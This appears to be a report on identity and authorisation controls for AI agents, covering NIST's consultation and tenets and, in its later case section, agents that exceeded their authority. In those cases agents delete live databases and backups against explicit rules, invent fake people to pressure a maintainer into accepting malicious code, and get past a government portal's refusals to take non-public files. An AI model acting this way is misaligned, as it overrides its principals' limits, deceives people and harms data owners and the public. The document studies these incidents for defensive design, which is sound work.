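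Six connectors are too few to show how common surplus access is. The comparison also relies on each product's list of tools, so it doesn't show which permissions the connectors use in practice. Watching an agent at work would show this, but an observer could mistake a rarely used permission for an unnecessary one. Suppose the invoice agent cancels a payment on 1% of days, independently of what happened on other days. The chance that it cancels nothing during 30 days of observation is:

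0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

If the company removed the permission after a quiet month, the agent could no longer stop a payment it had made by mistake. Reading the agent's code would show that it has a cancellation tool, but not how often the model uses it.

### What organisations say about their own controls

*What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a blog post by the API management vendor Zuplo, reports survey figures from Kiteworks, a security vendor. According to Kiteworks, 63% of organisations could not enforce purpose limits on their agents, 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. If the same organisations answered the first two questions, at least 23% could neither enforce purpose limits nor quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, because those two figures add up to 123%.

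Zuplo isn't quite right to treat the first figure as a measure of least privilege. A company could give its invoice agent very narrow permissions and still be unable to tell whether the agent read Harlow Print's bank details to pay a bill or to pass them on. That company would truthfully report that it can't enforce purpose limits. The 63% may therefore overstate how many organisations give their agents too much access.

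The second figure depends on what respondents mean by terminating an agent. One might mean shutting down the program, which could take seconds, while another might include cancelling every token the agent has passed to sub-agents.

Respondents also can report only what they know. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that when an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. A security manager might then report that no agent has exceeded its scope because the log doesn't identify any agents, so companies with poorer logs could report fewer problems.

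A more informative survey would ask each company for the result of a drill in which it picks one of its agents at random and times how long staff take to find the agent's owner, stop the agent and cancel its tokens. Kiteworks and Zuplo both sell products to companies that lack controls, so a published sample, questionnaire and drill procedure would make figures like these much easier to trust.

None of the three figures concerns shared accounts or named owners. The evidence on shared accounts comes from practitioners, including the OpenID Foundation (2026) members who reported agents using people's logins. NIST also calls credential sharing a common pattern, based on public comments and conversations with people in the industry. These reports make it very likely that the practice is widespread, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Some companies may have spoken to both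 organisations.

The evidence on ownership is similar. *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance* describes US agencies whose records of people and programs are scattered across many systems, which leaves security teams unsure who has access to what. Apostolu, who wrote it, works in marketing at Okta, which sells identity software. Scattered records are a plausible reason why an agent's owner might be hard to find, but he gives no figure for how often this happens.

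### Who answered NIST

NIST's consultation began with Booth and colleagues' concept paper, which was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products.

Booth and colleagues limited the first project to agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. They suggested office work, security analysis, and software development as settings. They excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, such as an unknown supplier's agent that asks the company for payment.

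Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a conference session on the consultation, reports over 600 formal responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme and co-wrote the concept paper, said there were around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He also said standards are normally much more mature by the time the NCCoE starts this kind of work.

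The more than 600 responses contain a lot of expertise, but the respondents chose themselves. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) opens with the company's experience of building digital identity software, and the company also offered to collaborate on demonstration projects. Companies like this know a great deal about how credentials fail, but they also benefit if NIST concludes that agents need the kind of credentials they build.

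The pattern is clearer in the responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) groups filings in which Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, the OpenID Foundation, Cloudflare and Ericsson asked for agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. GoDaddy, which sells web domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. The proposal may be good, but agreement among these companies is weaker evidence than agreement among their customers would be.

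Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones. Galluzzo said that more of them favoured extensions. In a comment on NIST's blog, the company Hushmesh argues for a fresh start. It says that an agent's trustworthiness depends on everything its operator relies on, including staff, computers and key storage, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. The bank would then be relying on the security of the company's identity service, the vendor's computers and perhaps a sub-agent's host. Hushmesh wants other parties to be able to verify each dependency, and says it has been working on the problem for years.

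### Fixed identity, intent and proof of authority

In August, NIST took a position on the concept paper's question of whether an agent's identity should be fixed. Its position was close to SpruceID's proposal of a persistent identity with temporary permissions. NIST wrote that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates it, and that a short-lived agent should have short-lived credentials and authorisations. It didn't say how long a company should keep the identifier of an agent that no longer exists.

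The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), one of the standards on NIST's list, would help with the records. It lets an organisation create, update and remove accounts across many services automatically. The company could use it to remove invoice-agent-0417's accounts from the payment and supplier systems when it retires the agent. SCIM doesn't authenticate the agent or authorise its payments, so the company would need other standards for those tasks.

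The concept paper also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to record both actions and intent in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Such a log would preserve the agent's stated intent even if it was false.

In its August post, NIST mentions a more practical approach called a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. A later check can then compare the agent's requests with the approved actions, whatever reasons the agent gives. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity verification company iProov, raised the same problem at a conference in October. An agent may show that it has authenticated with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified its specific intent.

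In August, NIST answered the question of how an agent proves its authority mostly by listing existing tools, such as rich authorization requests and transaction tokens. It also pointed to AuthZEN, a standard way for one system to request an access decision from another. The payment system could send the agent's identifier, the amount and the supplier to the company's policy service, which would return a yes or no. The company could then change the £5,000 limit in one place instead of in every system that deals with the agent.

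The policy service's approval is only as reliable as the facts in the request. Booth and colleagues therefore propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that the system can take this into account. If the payment request showed that Harlow Print's new account number came from an email, a rule could refuse the payment. They list this as a possible area for the project to explore and don't yet offer a method. It may be the most useful item on their list for preventing prompt injection, because the other items mostly establish who is asking and what they may do.

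They also ask what should happen when an agent combines information. An employee may be allowed to see each of 50 supplier contracts, but a table of all 50 suppliers' prices could be sensitive enough to need separate approval, and checking access to each contract would not show that.

### The August warnings

In the first post of its blog series on agent identity, published on 27 August, NIST warns about shared passwords, static keys, and agents that run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. Developers often find running agents this way convenient, but the agent can then do whatever the employee can, and the company struggles to keep a central list of its agents.

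Replacing the static keys wouldn't be enough. NIST observes that organisations often keep broad roles and old entitlements after they move to modern login systems. It also warns that an agent with tight limits may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. If the invoice agent can read a settings file containing the finance manager's old password, the agent's £5,000 limit protects the company much less. Limiting an agent therefore includes cleaning up other credentials it could find.

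Consumers are harder to protect, because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent. If the customer shares her password, the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that standards bodies such as the FIDO Alliance are working on ways to give agents their own logins, linked to the user, but that this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

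The post questions whether people should be asked to approve everything an agent does. An agent that keeps asking for access could train its user to click "allow" without reading. The post compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until they accept one. The comparison suggests that approval fatigue is likely, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests a tired user would approve.

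Approval requests can also become a way to collect secrets. MCP's elicitation feature lets a person supply extra information during a task. It might be used to ask which of two invoices to pay first, but also to ask for a password, which would let the agent log in as the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

Some readers thought NIST had left out a step. One comment on the post describes an agent that switches tools, passes work to another agent or finds a different route to its goal. Every identity and authorisation along the way could be valid, yet the agent might no longer be doing what the user intended. In another comment, the company Atsign points out that revocation has to cover data an agent has already received as well as its next request. Cancelling the invoice agent's token wouldn't remove a supplier's bank details from the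 agent's memory. Atsign says its product solves this, but the comment includes no test results.

### Protecting the keys behind the tokens

On 15 September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidance on protecting access tokens, which the August post had cited as a draft. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST uses to explain why the guidance is needed. Foreign attackers obtained a commercial signing key, used it to forge tokens, and entered government email accounts. They stole more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

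Theft of the signing key is worse than theft of one token, because the thief can make new tokens. A thief with the key of the company's authorization server could create a token naming invoice-agent-0417, the finance manager and any amount. The signature would be correct, so the payment system might accept the request even if the real agent had never made one.

The guidance covers the protection of signing keys, limits on what each key can sign for, token lifetimes, revocation and logging. It makes cloud providers responsible for protecting their keys and issuing tokens securely, and customers responsible for configuring access policies and reviewing permissions. Both have to act when somebody steals a key. The guidance deals mainly with tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one. Macaroons use a single secret key for both steps, so they fall outside its main scope.

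### The ten tenets

On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a US research organisation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, responses to the concept paper directly shaped the principles. Because of an executive order issued in September, NIST's recent pages use "SI" ("super intelligence") where the February paper used "AI".

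The tenets give each agent its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They keep its access small, temporary and revocable, and call for human involvement as the stakes rise. They also require a record that the agent can't alter, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

That separation answers much of the February question about intent. If the payment system's rules don't depend on the agent's reasoning, the agent can't gain authority by giving a convincing explanation. The finance manager can still use the explanation when she investigates a payment, but a false explanation wouldn't get money out of the company.

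NIST's answer to a confused deputy attack combines delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. In the Harlow Print fraud, delegation would show that the agent was acting for the finance manager. Least privilege would restrict the payment to the account on file, and keeping the policy separate from the agent would stop the bookkeeper's email from changing that restriction. With deterministic decisions, like those of Progent's checker, the payment system would refuse the new account every time.

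Involving people as the stakes rise should reduce approval fatigue, but the company has to recognise which requests are risky. The bookkeeper's £4,200 payment went to a supplier the company often paid, and it was under the limit, so a rule that sent the manager only large payments would have missed it. Sending her every change of bank account would have caught it and would probably interrupt her less often.

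NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update reports that NIST will use the tenets to guide demonstrations for organisations and consumers, a broader scope than the project Booth and colleagues outlined in February. One demonstration, described by the NCCoE in September, will test identification, authentication and authorisation for agents in software development and operations. The final product will be a practice guide with working examples. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page now invites comments on a rolling basis, so the advice may change as the laboratory work proceeds.

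### Where practice falls short of the advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* had already given much of this advice on 1 May. It came from six national cyber agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

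The agencies tell organisations to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". They also warn that a confused deputy leaves logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. An organisation that verified every agent's name and kept complete logs could still be slow to detect a confused deputy if it left the agents' permissions broad.

The agencies' advice is not binding on most companies. The evidence on whether companies follow it, or NIST's similar advice, varies a good deal.

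| Advice | Evidence of current practice | What a useful measurement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity | NIST and OpenID Foundation members describe agents using people's logins | The share of agents that do so |
| Grant only the access a task needs | Six connectors requested surplus permissions | How often agents use the surplus, and what harm results |
| Enforce the agent's purpose | 63% of organisations in Kiteworks's figures say they can't | The share of out-of-purpose requests that each system refuses |
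| Stop a misbehaving agent quickly | 60% in the same figures say they can't | The time needed to stop the agent and cancel its tokens |
| Save human approval for risky actions | NIST warns of approval fatigue | How many harmful requests busy people approve |
| Keep a record the agent can't alter | The agencies warn of logs that look legitimate | Whether investigators can find the cause of a harmful action |

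The case for narrower access is the strongest, because the connectors show that the gap exists and experiments such as Progent's show that closing it can stop attacks. Specialists agree at least as widely that each agent needs its own identity. Separate identities should help a company find and suspend the right agent after a fraud. The NCCoE could measure how much they help by staging the same fraud twice in its laboratory, once with agents sharing an employee's login and once with each agent using its own, and comparing how long investigators take to stop the payments without interrupting anyone else's work.

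## Case reports: identified agents that exceeded their authority

Outside the laboratory, agents have deleted live databases and opened non-public files on a government server. The incidents vary widely, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: whether anyone could identify the agent, whose credential it used, what that credential allowed, what the agent was supposed to be doing, and who answered for its actions afterwards.

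| Incident | Who could identify the agent? | Credential used | What it allowed | Stated purpose | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | Its user | Unknown, but the agent had access to the live database | Deleting live data | Building software, under an order to change nothing | Replit |
| Salesloft Drift thefts, August 2025 | Nobody: the tokens pointed to Drift, not to the thieves | Drift's tokens | Reading customers' sales records | Connecting a chat product to those records | Salesloft |
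| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | PocketOS; unknown whether its hosting company could | A token made for managing web domains | Deleting live data and backups | A routine task on a test system | PocketOS and its hosting company; legal responsibility unknown |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, from August | None | Nothing: the agent had no permission to open the non-public files | Researching public spending on medicines | OpenAI |
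| AISI's live-internet runs, July 2026 | AISI, but not the outsiders the agents contacted | Accounts that agents had created; unknown for some actions | Proposing code and sending messages | Solving a security challenge | AISI |

### Failures that better identity could have prevented

Drift, a chat product made by Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025, thieves used Drift's access tokens to take records from those accounts. The tokens were genuine, so the requests looked like Drift's own. The thieves could use the access customers had given Drift without making the chat software itself misbehave.

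DPoP would have made a copied token useless without its key, so this is the clearest case for better identity. Narrower tokens would have reduced the loss no matter who held them.

In April 2026, an AI agent used the wrong credential, with no theft involved. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working on a test copy of the product. According to a commentary on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It did so with a token from a file unrelated to the task.

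Somebody had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

The token was meant for managing domains, but Railway's system didn't enforce that. PocketOS hadn't realised how much the token allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. If Railway had accepted the token only from the program that managed domains, the agent's request might have failed, but that protection would have been weak if the program's key was on the same computer as the agent. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the deletion wherever the key was kept.

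The Verge also advises caution about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the agent's written explanation, in which it said it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. A model's explanation of itself is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion is better supported. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reports that Railway helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. One new safeguard, a delay before deletions take effect, should help even when a request comes from the right agent with the right token.

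### Failures that identity would not have stopped

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a user's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive later apologised. The user knew which agent he was using, so a stronger credential would not have prevented the deletion. To enforce his instruction, someone would have had to block the agent from changing the live database while the instruction was in force.

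In July 2026, AISI found a similar gap between what agents could access and what they were meant to do with that access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. The challenge took place on simulated networks, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The runs therefore involved the live internet, unlike AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions there, some aimed at real people.

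| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21% of the Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count is weak evidence of how many agents would behave this way.

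That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It could propose the change but not approve it, so it invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. He was in the same position as the clerk who edits supplier records for the invoice agent, and his refusal kept the agent's authority close to its permissions.

When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent considered starting again under a new identity, much like the cheats in Friedman and Resnick's model. It also left behind accounts that later agents found and used, so an account name no longer identified a single agent. Stricter identity checks on the site might have kept out the invented supporters, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent from proposing the same code under its real name, so the project would still have needed a careful maintainer.

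*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) contrasts these runs with incidents in which agents defeat the controls around them. The agents stayed inside AISI's sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. Bhushan attributes the problem to the agents' available capability being broader than their intended authority, which in Miller's terms means they had too much authority.

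The diagnosis is right, but the remedy fits the case less well. Bhushan, who designs identity and authorisation systems for companies, wants every action to carry proof of who delegated it, with authority narrowing at each step. This could work between systems that all check the proof. But GitHub, the site where the agent proposed its code, lets the public open accounts and propose changes, so it had no reason to ask for a delegation from AISI.

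AISI did control its own network, and it is now adding finer limits on internet access to these tests, as it had already done in all its other evaluations. A list of approved sites may not be enough, because an agent could download a tool from the same site where it posts malicious code. Allowing the download but blocking the post would require checking the details of each request, as Progent does.

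The agents had no instructions against using the internet this way, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was affecting the real world. The runs are therefore good evidence that the access was too wide, but less certain evidence about what the agent would do to people it knew were real.

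The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. They knew throughout which agents they were running, but they had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. The alert came from a general security system that detected unusual traffic.

### Failures that identity would only have made traceable

By contrast, Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, didn't know that an agent had been there. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it never meant to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

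The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australian ministers said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found another way in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

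The agent used no account or password, so the company and the portal had no credential whose permissions they could restrict. A perfect identifier, an accurate manifest and a named owner would not have fixed the weakness in the portal. The declared purpose is more useful, at least for judging the agent's conduct afterwards, because research into published statistics doesn't require internal files and the agent had clearly gone beyond its job. But the purpose was in OpenAI's records, where the portal couldn't check it.

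An identifier on the agent's requests might have helped Services Australia trace them to OpenAI, if somebody had examined the logs. Nobody had noticed anything by September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

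The same OpenAI review found activity at other Australian sites, where it was less clear whether the agents had permission. Agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI said it wasn't certain whether the information should have been accessible. Days earlier, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that the agents' dealings with the other sites appeared normal. A working key can't settle this disagreement, because anyone who finds it can use it and it doesn't record who was meant to use it or for what purpose.

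Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also had trouble tracing the agents from an OpenAI evaluation that gained access to its systems in July. The company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which language model was behind it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI later worked out that the agents were its own. An agent that has gone outside its task can't be relied on to identify itself, so the laboratory's network would have to add an identifier to outgoing requests.

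### Who answered for the Medicare agent

OpenAI built the model, chose its task and ran it on the company's own systems. No vendor or customer shared the blame, so the case is an unusually simple test of accountable ownership. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the early dates from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
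|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |
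| 6 October | Kwon apologises at the parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from its review |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Better identifiers might have shortened the first period by giving Services Australia a way to trace the agent. They could not have shortened the second, because by then OpenAI knew whose agent it was.

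Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. He also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable, but he accepted that neither was good enough. The delay continued inside the government, where Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. An ownership record that names the operator is of limited use in an emergency if the operator doesn't know whom to call or has no deadline for calling.

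The email was also wrong or incomplete about credentials. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed any. But according to IT-Online, the company's apology nearly three weeks later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The review may have found more in the meantime. The difference mattered to Services Australia because an agency that knows somebody has copied its credentials can replace them at once.

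OpenAI answered for the agent in several ways. It told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day to review past activity. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear at the hearing.

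Most of this disclosure was voluntary. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged they could choose whether to report such breaches. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI was known to own the agent, but it still decided for itself when to disclose the breach.

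Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described mandatory reporting as one of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

The review also recommends that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence. As Bot Mutiny describes it, a company would commit this offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Such a law would make it harder for a developer to escape responsibility by showing that nobody there had intended the breach. It might help PocketOS less, because several companies played a part. Anthropic built the model, Cursor supplied the agent, Railway accepted the token, and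 PocketOS had left the token where the agent could use it. A court would have to decide what reasonable steps each should have taken.

### What the cases leave uncounted

These cases don't show how often agents exceed their authority. PocketOS's story became public because its founder wrote about it, and the Medicare breach because OpenAI sent an email. Other owners may have kept quiet. CTech relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks about agents misusing a German wiki before that incident became public.

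AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 can't be applied to ordinary uses such as paying invoices, because the institute had switched off the developers' filters and set a difficult security task with the internet open. OpenAI's figures are harder to turn into a rate. Its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but the number of organisations it notified isn't a count of incidents, since one run could affect several organisations and several runs could affect the same one. The total also depends on which problems OpenAI was able to recognise. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government sites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search would have found one.

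Cases where limits work are even less visible. When a payment system refuses a misled agent's request, journalists have nothing to report, and the company may not look into why the agent made the request. To learn how often limits work, researchers would need services to report how many requests they refused, with enough detail to separate dangerous requests from harmless mistakes.

The Medicare case includes one such refusal. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent away from its non-public data shortly before the agent moved on to the portal. If the portal had also kept it out, OpenAI might have had nothing to report, and neither refusal would then have appeared in a list of incidents.
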